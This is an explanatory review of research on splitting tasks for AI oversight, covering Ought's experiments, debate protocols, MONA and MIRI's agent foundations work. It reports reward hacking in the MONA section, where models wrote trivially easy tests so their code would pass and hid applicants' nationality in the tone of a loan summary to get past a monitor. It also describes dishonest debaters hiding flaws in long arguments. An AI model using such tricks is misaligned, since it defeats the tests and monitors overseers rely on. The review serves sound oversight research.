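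Ought next turned to forecasting, and the first version of Elicit was a tool for people who estimate the probability of future events. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) presents forecasting as a "proving ground" for safely handing over human thinking to machines. It lists factored cognition among several "yet unproven" approaches that AI systems would probably need to forecast better than people. Ought's staff later said that good forecasts depended more on good research and reasoning than on forecasting software, so they rebuilt Elicit as a research assistant.

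Ought described this as a continuation. Its founder said that language models could now do the work human participants had done, and that an applied setting brought the research closer to how people would use such systems. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes factored cognition as the fundamental problem in building any system that relies on process supervision, because a developer must divide a long task into short steps that make sense on their own before supervising them.

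The argument makes factored cognition more important but is not evidence that splitting tasks works. Ought also conceded that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all its parts together, but that this gradually destroys the parts' meaning. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced the more structured ones.

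Elicit also tested an easier version of the question. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for instance, the software might ask a model whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. Ought's developers had worked out these smaller questions in advance, whereas the 2019 judges had to come up with their own. There was no malicious expert, and users could check the answer in the paper.

Ought published one more piece of work on the general method in 2022, a software library and tutorial for building programs out of many small calls to a language model. Its departure from the method therefore lasted from the end of 2019, when the experiments stopped, until Elicit spun off in September 2023. Other people's work from that period counts as a successor to the experiments, though Ought was still promoting the idea.

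### John Wentworth's objection

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the direction had been hopeless from the start. He called his post an uncharitable rant that gave his intuitions rather than his considered view. He compared Christiano's tree of helpers to an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect it to work better than real ones.

Wentworth's main evidence came from ordinary working life. People at companies constantly try to divide up thinking, and in his experience they do it badly, even though a solution would be worth a great deal of money. A business owner who needs a contract hires a lawyer, but the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, so an owner who also knew contract law would usually get a better contract. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems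 well, but he thought alignment would require splitting nearly every problem, so a single one that couldn't be split could ruin the result.

He added that good intentions would not help. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores their task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, others will pass it up. A huge tree produces many such messages, and those that spread best reach the top, whether or not they are true.

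Wentworth also cited the relay experiment. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that in the end one person would ignore them and solve the problem alone. But Goldhaber and Evans describe a problem on which players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

Wei Dai replied that the comparison with companies was misleading because economists attribute many organizational failures to members wanting different things, and copies of one model might all want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had seen coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who all seemed to share a goal. Another commenter described housemates early in the pandemic who fully trusted one another but lacked information about each other's costs, which trust alone could not provide. They spent hours each week negotiating rules until they agreed that anyone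 could take a risk if they paid the others a set price for it.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that AI helpers have advantages over employees. Developers could spend enormous effort teaching one model to work well with others, and every copy would then know how, whereas a company has to train each person separately. Wentworth accepted this point but replied that the proposals should then center on such protocols, and that someone should be testing them on people. Before the first relay, Shah had also predicted that a hard puzzle would take players working ten minutes each more than 50 times as long as it would take one person. Shah was more optimistic than Wentworth, but both expected the relay to fail, so its failure does little to show which of them is right.

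Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, said that people could trade real-world examples for and against splitting problems forever, and that it was more interesting to discuss how the field should update on research results. Wentworth replied that everyday examples are far more plentiful than experiments and much easier to get. He is right that they count as evidence, and they make it unlikely that people can split nearly every problem. They don't show how well identical, well-practiced helpers would do, and Ought didn't test that either, because its participants had only started to develop strategies.

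### What Ought left unanswered

Iterated amplification needs splitting to work better with larger trees. In its last experiment, Ought could not show that arguments with two levels of support did better than arguments with one, and it suggested that the two might be too similar to compare. The largest trees in the earlier game were the ones people failed to finish.

When every step has to pass, a larger tree of steps gives judges more chances to reject a true claim. If judges correctly accept each valid step 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a true claim with four steps passes 66 percent of the time and one with 50 steps passes less than 1 percent of the time. Combining several judgments per step could reduce these errors, but Ought had not found a method that worked across settings.

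**Can workers spot manipulation?** In the last experiment, judges at one intermediate setting accepted 9 of the 25 false claims. Ought employees wrote the arguments in limited space, and a capable AI system might write far more persuasive ones. Ought said in 2019 that the method would have to work even against a very strong malicious expert.

In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2 on human examples to see whether a model could learn to split problems by itself. The model matched the human way of splitting estimation problems 15 percent of the time. A system built on GPT-2 answered about 30 percent of a set of multi-part web search questions. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising, but it never got as far as the textbook problem, where a worker has to learn something new before the question makes sense.

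## Who worked on task decomposition after Ought

Ought left open whether larger trees of small tasks work better, whether isolated workers can resist a malicious expert, and whether models can learn to split problems on their own, including those that take a person weeks of study. Its case for process supervision was also untested on questions whose answers nobody can check. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities have since worked on most of this, often for their own reasons.

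### Splitting tasks among language models

OpenAI's alignment team, managed by Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, tried task decomposition on whole novels. A person needs many hours to read a book before they can judge a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a program to cut each book into passages. GPT-3 summarized each passage, then summarized the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book.

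People wrote example summaries for single points in this tree and compared pairs of the model's attempts. Someone judging a summary near the top read the summaries below it instead of the book. Collecting the same data without splitting the books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. The final summaries were as good as human ones for about 5 percent of books. The other summaries often left out important details or missed the wider context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best summary from a model trained only to imitate people mentions a woman named Laura with breast cancer, but not the 2008 election. Further training on people's comparisons produced a summary that opens with the election.

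This project is the clearest early successor to Ought's experiments. It used Christiano's general method, and Wu and colleagues cite Ought for the open question of how far natural tasks can be split. They did not investigate this question because a book has an obvious way to divide it. But passages late in a book made little sense alone, so the researchers also had to show the model its earlier summaries.

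Ought published its last paper on task decomposition in January 2023, eight months before Elicit became a separate company. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer improves a program made of many calls to a language model. The developer starts with a simple split, such as finding the section of a medical paper that mentions a placebo and then extracting the description. They test it on papers with known answers, find the call that failed, and split or reword that part. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 percent for describing placebos, from 53 to 70 percent for judging whether participants kept to a treatment, and from 38 to 69 percent for questions about language-processing papers.

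The gains came mostly from helping the model handle long documents. The developer also always had the correct answer, so the method doesn't show how to improve a program on questions nobody can check. Reppert and colleagues also point to a 2022 finding by other researchers that when a model got every subquestion right, it still got the whole question wrong about 40 percent of the time.

Anthropic came closest to Ought's original setup. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted a model's written reasoning to reflect how it actually reached its answer. They compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one text. In the second method, it writes and answers subquestions, also in one text. In factored decomposition, it writes subquestions,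 and a separate copy of the model answers each one without seeing the original question.

The researchers then inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning to see whether the answer changed, as it should if the model relies on that reasoning. They also added misleading hints to the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy change with a misleading hint |
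|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Splitting the question protected the model from the hints only when the subquestions were answered in separate contexts, presumably because a copy that never sees the hint can't follow it. When the subquestions were all in a single text, the model resisted the hints less well than with ordinary chain of thought. This is good evidence for Ought's insistence on self-contained pieces, though using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points. While preparing the examples for the prompt, the researchers also saw the model write subquestions that made no sense on their own.

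None of these projects had a large tree of subtasks. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system, MAKER, had finished a task of more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Strong models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks.

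In MAKER, each call to a small model made one move. The model saw the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else. Several calls voted on every move, and an answer won once it was ahead of every other answer by a fixed number of votes. If each call is right with probability p, the required lead is k and the task has s steps, the chance of finishing without an error is at least roughly:

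chance of success = (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)^(−s)

If each call is right 99 percent of the time, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of getting every move right to about 34 percent, and a lead of four raises it to about 99 percent. The model that Meyerson and colleagues used was wrong less than 1 percent of the time, so a lead of three was enough.

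Ought lacked this kind of error correction for its many-step arguments, but its judges also did not meet the conditions that this correction needs. The right answer has to be more common than any single wrong one, and different calls must not make the same mistake. In a test on 10,000 moves, two runs never went wrong on the same move. But a misleading quotation from a film review could mislead all of Ought's judges, and more votes would not have fixed that. Meyerson and colleagues also put the strategy in every prompt, to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than find one. They describe finding good ways to split a task as an open question.

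### Rewarding steps

Ought wanted people to check steps because, for the questions it cared about, nobody can judge the result in time. The best-known work on checking steps used mathematics problems, whose answers anyone can look up. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared feedback on final results with feedback on each step of a solution. Leike, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever were among the OpenAI researchers on the project. According to the version published in 2024, feedback on steps did significantly better, and the resulting model solved 78 percent of a sample of difficult problems. OpenAI also released the 800,000 human judgments of steps used to train its best reward model, a model that scores another model's work.

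Researchers scored each step to get more right answers, since step scores let a training program locate the error in a solution and a score for the final answer does not. Ought had hoped that supervising steps would make people trust conclusions they had no other way to check. Scoring steps without asking people to judge them can still improve accuracy, but it no longer serves Ought's purpose.

Asking people to judge each step is expensive, so researchers soon automated the judging. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, a common method has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the last step scores 0.75. The score depends only on final answers, so a step that nobody understands scores well if it tends to lead to the right answer. The method gives no score when nobody knows the right answer.

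Most of this research still concerns problems with clear answers. *PRO-Step* (late 2026) described work on step-scoring models as concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. Some researchers have moved beyond formal reasoning, and *BioPRM* (2026) describes a model that judges each step of a biology lab protocol. For AI agents, which act over many steps, it is often unclear whether a single action is right, so researchers estimate this from the outcome, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that a model trained directly against a step-scoring model can exploit the scoring model's quirks without reasoning any better.

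#### MONA

Google DeepMind's method MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is much closer to Ought's aim. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were worried about reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. Over several steps this can be hard to see, because an early step that looks harmless may set up a later trick. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans by giving an action credit for everything that follows. MONA gives credit only for the action's own reward and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be:

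- ordinary training: value of an action = its own reward + expected later rewards
- MONA: value of an action = its own reward + the overseer's approval

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivially easy tests, and its code passed them but failed better tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better code.

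In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances in a more doubtful tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide, which the monitor did not detect. Changing the nationality did not change the MONA model's decisions. The third setting was a simple grid world in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, and MONA prevented that as well.

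In the two language-model settings, both kinds of training used the same rewards for each step, so rewarding steps alone didn't prevent the tricks. The source of the approval also mattered. When the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion of a loan summary with the result of letting a fixed model finish the decision, the hidden nationality signals came back. This replacement closely resembles scoring a step by how often it leads to the right answer, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA rules out several such automatic methods. The experiment is the best evidence so far that Ought's distinction matters in practice. But it is small, with two steps per task in both language-model settings, and the researchers designed all three settings to encourage cheating.

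MONA can keep a system from learning good strategies, and its inventors don't recommend it for today's systems. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved that move, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn moves like it. Reppert and colleagues at Ought had predicted something similar in 2023, writing that without better tools outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

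MONA also doesn't address single steps that look good but aren't. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit they can judge accurately, which assumes that hard tasks have such units. Ought started with the question of whether they do. Some of the same people are involved. Rohin Shah, who had argued with John Wentworth on LessWrong about whether AI helpers could split up work, is MONA's senior researcher. Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea of training on approval to a 2014 proposal by Christiano.

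### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and split the disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach something a person can judge. In theory, the judge could settle a question whose full justification is far too long to read, because the debaters would lead them to the step that is wrong. Ought's 2019 reading game, with an honest expert and a malicious one, was much the same.

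Beth Barnes and Christiano tested this with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. *Debate update* describes rules they invented to stop various kinds of cheating. For instance, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so they let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater, which did not know where the argument had gone since. They could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long that both sides know it contains an error but neither knows where.

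Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge, is prime. Fast tests show that it isn't, though nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. If the debaters keep dividing the range, the judge will nearly always end up at a small range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will appear to be right.

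Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge for long, but their physics questions were harder. A debater defending a false answer could pick a related claim that was about 50 percent likely to be true, assume it, and repeat. After enough rounds, the debater either had a true claim to defend or had collected enough false ones to support almost anything. Honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 steps with less than half the tree written out. Judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step for the honest side to win.

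They concluded that the problem might limit debate as well as iterated amplification, the method Ought was investigating. They believed that people could trust an argument if it was small or if a few errors would not make it wrong, but that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments. Their evidence was a modest number of human arguments in one subject, but the problem also occurred in free-form debates, so their rules did not cause it.

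#### Two attempts at a fix

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by giving up the recursive splitting. The honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing power, but it has to write out the whole argument, and the judge checks only a small part of it. For a large software change, the debater would have to document how and why every part works.

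The same three researchers and others brought the splitting back two years later. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two AI systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely a "yes" is to be correct.
2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, without having to find the false one.
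4. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim.
5. At the bottom, human judgment settles one small claim.

The prover earns rewards for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors, and the possible reward grows each round. Suppose a dishonest prover has five subclaims and knows that one is false, but not which. The estimator can give each a 20 percent chance of being the false one. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 20 percentage points. If the prover repeats this one level down, the error shrinks to 4 points, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

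The proof that an honest prover wins requires that the prover can answer every subquestion in the tree correctly and that the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

If eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Choosing two of the eight at random to be wrong gives each a one in four chance of being wrong and always removes the majority, so ρ is 4. By the same definition, an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10.

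Given both assumptions, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful, where d is the number of levels. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can always keep the average payoff close to that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This part of the theorem holds even when the argument is unstable, so when the assumptions fail, the protocol rejects some true arguments but still does not reward false ones. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, training that reaches an equilibrium produces a prover that answers nearly every question correctly.

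The estimator's work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks with depth. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, it is 1/4096, and the estimator needs much more computing power to keep its errors smaller than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect savings over writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, which excludes arguments where every subclaim has to hold.

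Stability is close to what Barnes and Christiano meant by a robust argument in 2020, so the theorem gives a way to check a kind of argument they already trusted. It does not help with the decisions they worried about, whose justifications may not be robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgments. This is reasonable advice for a judge, but an AI system may still be right when only a fragile argument supports its answer.

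Irving worked on the protocol with researchers from Google DeepMind while he was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original theorem. Three newer co-authors from US universities found the error and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

#### Oversight without a second debater

Debate also assumes that one of the two systems is telling the truth. In July 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi showed in *How to Avoid Debate* how to drop that assumption for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the human judgments in them are wrong. If a single AI system defends a false result, more than that share of its claimed judgments must be false, so a person can catch it by checking a random sample. If the share is 1 percent, 300 checks would miss the deception about 5 percent of the time. Most of the paper's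 mathematics is about preventing the system from changing its claimed judgments once it knows which ones the person will check. Chen, Kalai and Xi thank the UK institute's Alignment Project for its support.

Three months later, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presented a more efficient way to do that. An AI model's operator can save its state, ask it one question, restore the saved state and ask another, so the model answers each question with no record of the others. Barnes and Christiano's rule about questioning a saved copy of a debater relied on the same property. Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations with up to 67 million judgments and needed to check only about 76. They used a small program that recognizes handwritten digits in place of a human judge. The method's guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere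 its operator doesn't rewind.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that no method of this kind works for every computation, because when a result depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to check them all.

#### Tests with judges

Theorems describe ideal players, and experiments with real judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five studies with 507 people and more than 40 studies with language models as judges. The studies recorded judges' beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of debate from what the judges already knew. Debate helped people, especially those who were less confident. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

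According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier work had compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in skill between judge and debaters, but every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger. That is a poor sign for debate, which is meant for systems much more capable than people.

### Reasoning models and teams of agents

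At the end of 2024, the editors of the Shallow Review asked whether OpenAI's o1 was "the revenge of factored cognition". OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out long reasoning before answering, so it solves hard problems in many small steps.

A reasoning model's chain of thought doesn't meet Ought's original condition, which was that each worker saw only one piece of the problem, so a person could judge that piece without knowing the rest. A reasoning model has access to the whole problem and all its earlier reasoning when it writes each step. If its training rewards only the final answer, it isn't rewarded for writing steps that a person would endorse. A person who reads the steps also can't be sure that they produced the answer. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a mistake in an older model's chain of thought, the model kept its answer about nine times out of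 ten.

Teams of agents come closer. One model divides a job among other models, which usually work in separate contexts. *COALESCE* (2025) describes systems that plan the whole division in advance and others that revise it as they go, and identifies errors that spread from one subtask to the next as a key difficulty. A subtask can take hours, such as writing and testing part of a program, and is usually judged by whether the result runs. That makes the teams more like the companies in Wentworth's comparison than like Ought's workers, who had 15 minutes each.

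| System | Who divides the task | What each worker sees | Can a person check each piece? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's book summaries | A fixed program | One passage or group of summaries, plus earlier summaries | Yes |
| Ought's literature programs | A developer | The part of the paper it needs | Yes |
| Anthropic's factored decomposition | The model | One subquestion | Usually |
| MAKER | The researchers | One position in the puzzle and the strategy | Yes |
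| Reasoning models such as o1 | The model | Everything so far | Single steps, but not what they depend on |
| Teams of agents | A model | A subtask, often a large one | Often not |

Developers have found that splitting up work makes models more capable, as Ought expected. But when a model works out its own approach to a hard problem, the pieces are mostly not the kind that Ought wanted people to check. MAKER does split work into pieces of that kind, but its researchers supplied the plan.

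### Verdicts

| Ought's question | Later work | Verdict | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can workers who see only one piece solve hard problems together? | Book summaries, Anthropic's factored decomposition | Partly taken up | Only where a good way to divide the task is easy to find |
| Do larger trees stay reliable? | MAKER | Partly taken up | Only where workers make different mistakes and already have a plan |
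| Can judges resist a malicious expert? | Debate experiments and theory | Continued | No, except in theory for stable or robust arguments |
| Can a model learn to split problems by itself? | Prompted decomposition, teams of agents | Taken up in changed form | Models do it routinely, but not so that people can check the pieces |
| Can people supervise steps when they can't judge the result? | MONA; step-scoring models | Continued by MONA, in changed form by most others | No |
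| Can many short tasks replace a long period of learning? | None visible | Dormant | No |

Others partly took up factored cognition. Most of the verdicts are the same whether the count starts at the end of 2019 or at Elicit's spin-off in September 2023. The earlier date brings in the book summaries, Anthropic's study and the mathematics work, while the later one leaves MONA, MAKER and most of the debate theory. The later date weakens only the case that others took up the question about isolated workers, since MAKER is then the main evidence that anyone is working on it.

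Ought deserves limited credit for debate, the part of this work that continued most strongly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate a year before Ought's reading game, and the theory would probably have developed without Ought. OpenAI's book project can more plausibly be called a successor, because it cites Ought's question and Christiano helped run it. MONA is connected to Ought mostly through Christiano's earlier ideas and Shah's interest in them.

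The dormant question is whether task decomposition can solve an exercise from halfway through a math textbook, the case Stuhlmüller was least sure about in 2018. Anthropic's questions mostly needed facts that the model already had, and MAKER's workers received the strategy in the prompt. No worker in these experiments had to learn a new concept to understand the question.

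## The agent foundations problems MIRI left open

MIRI's agent foundations team studied what it means for a system to reason, choose and have goals when it is part of the world it acts on. This question comes before the one Ought studied, which was whether people could supervise an AI system's reasoning. The team set out the problems in a technical agenda in 2014 and reorganized them in a series of illustrated posts in 2018.

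The paper version of *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through a screen, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, others in it can predict her, and she can alter her own mind.

Most theories of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei, who is separate from his environment. The clearest example is AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and it considers only computable environments, so it can't reason about itself as part of its environment.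 *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) turns several informal criticisms of this limitation into theorems.

| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | What probability should a reasoner give to something that follows from what it knows, but that it hasn't had time to work out? |
| Decision theory and counterfactuals | How can an agent compare its options when it may be able to predict its own choice? |
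| Self-trust, or tiling | When can an agent trust a smarter version of itself? |
| Corrigibility | How can people build a system that lets them correct it or switch it off, when this gets in the way of its goals? |
| Ontology identification | What happens to a goal when the agent learns that the world doesn't contain the things the goal mentions? |
| Subsystem alignment | How can an agent search for solutions without creating parts that have goals of their own? |

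Demski and Garrabrant thought researchers had the wrong basic concepts of agency, and that developers who still had those concepts when they built very powerful systems would be in a bad position. They did not expect a real AI system to cause harm by being bad at counterfactuals, and they weren't imagining systems written in formal logic. They compared their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering.

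One objection is that evolution produced human brains without understanding any of this, as Demski and Garrabrant concede in a footnote. Developers also get capable models by searching for weights that score well, with no theory of agency. But Demski and Garrabrant worried about this kind of search because it can produce a capable system whose goals differ from the ones it was selected for.

### Logical induction

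A person can know exactly how a program works and still be unsure what it will output, because they haven't run it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that follows from the definition of pi, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 50 percent chance and will buy or sell shares at that price. Each day, a slow source of proofs, such as a program that lists theorems, settles a few more statements, and the reasoner sets new prices.

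A trader is a strategy that uses the history of prices to decide what to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if computing its trades for day n takes time at most polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every way of labeling statements true or false that fits the proofs so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed amount. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

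Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on. So a reasoner that meets the criterion has to raise the price.

Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a proof shows that at least one of two statements is true, and shares in them sell for 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must together be worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves or disproves either statement. Prices that allow no such trades must be consistent with one another.

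Garrabrant and colleagues also require a trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change, which protects the criterion from paradox. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price from 50 cents up, so no price would be stable. When orders change smoothly, there is a price in between at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

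"Logical Induction" proves that, for any source of proofs, a computable algorithm meets the logical induction criterion, and it derives twelve kinds of good behavior from that criterion. The reasoner's prices, which serve as its probabilities, settle down and in the limit obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns patterns long before the proofs arrive. For example, if a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, running it on the nth input might take centuries. The reasoner still eventually learns to be nearly certain, by day n, that the nth output will be one of the three. If no reasoner with similar computing power can predict the digits of pi, it gives a distant digit a 10 percent chance of being a 7. It also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, and to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones.

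This was the team's most complete result, but it only covers the algorithm's behavior in the long run. No general method can calculate how long the good behavior takes to appear, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". The algorithm also doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about or make decisions. The team compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run, but whose basic idea of weighing many experts by their accuracy is now common in machine learning.

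### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor

An agent that can improve itself, or build a better agent, needs some assurance that the new version will pursue the same goals. MIRI's researchers called this the tiling problem, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote the first paper on it in 2013. The agent can't get this assurance by predicting what its successor will do, because a successor it could predict in detail would be no smarter than it is. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a drive to a new city, where the driver chooses the route in advance and trusts their later self with the individual steps.

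The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any set of axioms strong enough to describe its own proofs. Where □P means "P is provable from the axioms", the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove that a proof of P would make P true, then they prove P itself. If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then claiming that a proof of P would make it true amounts to claiming that no such proof exists, and so that the axioms are consistent. Axioms that prove their own consistency therefore also prove 0 = 1. This is Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which Löb's theorem extends to every other statement.

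The theorem blocks self-trust as follows:

1. Agent A acts only when it has proved, from its axioms, that the action is safe.
2. A wants to build a faster agent, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.
3. A can't list B's actions in advance, so it has to prove that whatever B does will be safe.
4. A knows that B will act only after proving that the action is safe.
5. To get from "B has a proof that the action is safe" to "the action is safe", A must prove from its own axioms that such a proof would be correct, for every action B might take.
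6. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove this for an action also prove that the action is safe.
7. A's axioms would therefore prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

A can therefore approve B only if A's own safety proofs are worthless. A could avoid this by using stronger axioms than B, such as B's axioms plus the assumption that everything they prove is true. But B's successor would then need even weaker axioms. An agent that starts with a hundred such extra assumptions runs out after a hundred generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before, although the purpose was to build smarter agents.

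An agent that trusts its later selves without any proof has a different problem. Each day it can do a job or leave it for tomorrow, and it trusts tomorrow's version to do it, so it never does the job. The researchers called this the procrastination paradox. They found designs that avoid both problems, but only for limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough result rather than the best one. Logical induction offers a looser kind of trust, based on probabilities instead of proofs, but it describes a reasoner that makes no decisions and so has no successors to approve.

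#### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for much simpler choices. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It wants as much money as possible and knows its own program. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

If the agent found a proof that "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5, which would make the first half of the claim true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the claim would therefore make it true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem the claim is provable. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

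One remedy is to make the agent occasionally do something it didn't expect to do, so that it learns what its other options lead to. Demski and Garrabrant reply with the example of an applicant for a security job whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft but would never hire a habitual thief. An agent that learns about stealing only from random thefts would wrongly conclude that it could steal habitually and still be hired.

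Their card game illustrates a related problem. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. When she holds a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50 percent and she loses 25 cents every time.

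Wei Dai's updateless decision theory gets this right, because an agent that uses it follows whatever policy it would have chosen before seeing the card. But choosing that policy requires foreseeing every situation that might come up. An agent smaller than its world can't do that, and nobody had found a version of the theory that works for such an agent.

### Why the shutdown proposals failed

Corrigibility looks like the most practical of the six problems. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong published a paper on a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should do its job normally until someone presses the button, then shut down. It shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press, and any agents it builds should also obey the button.

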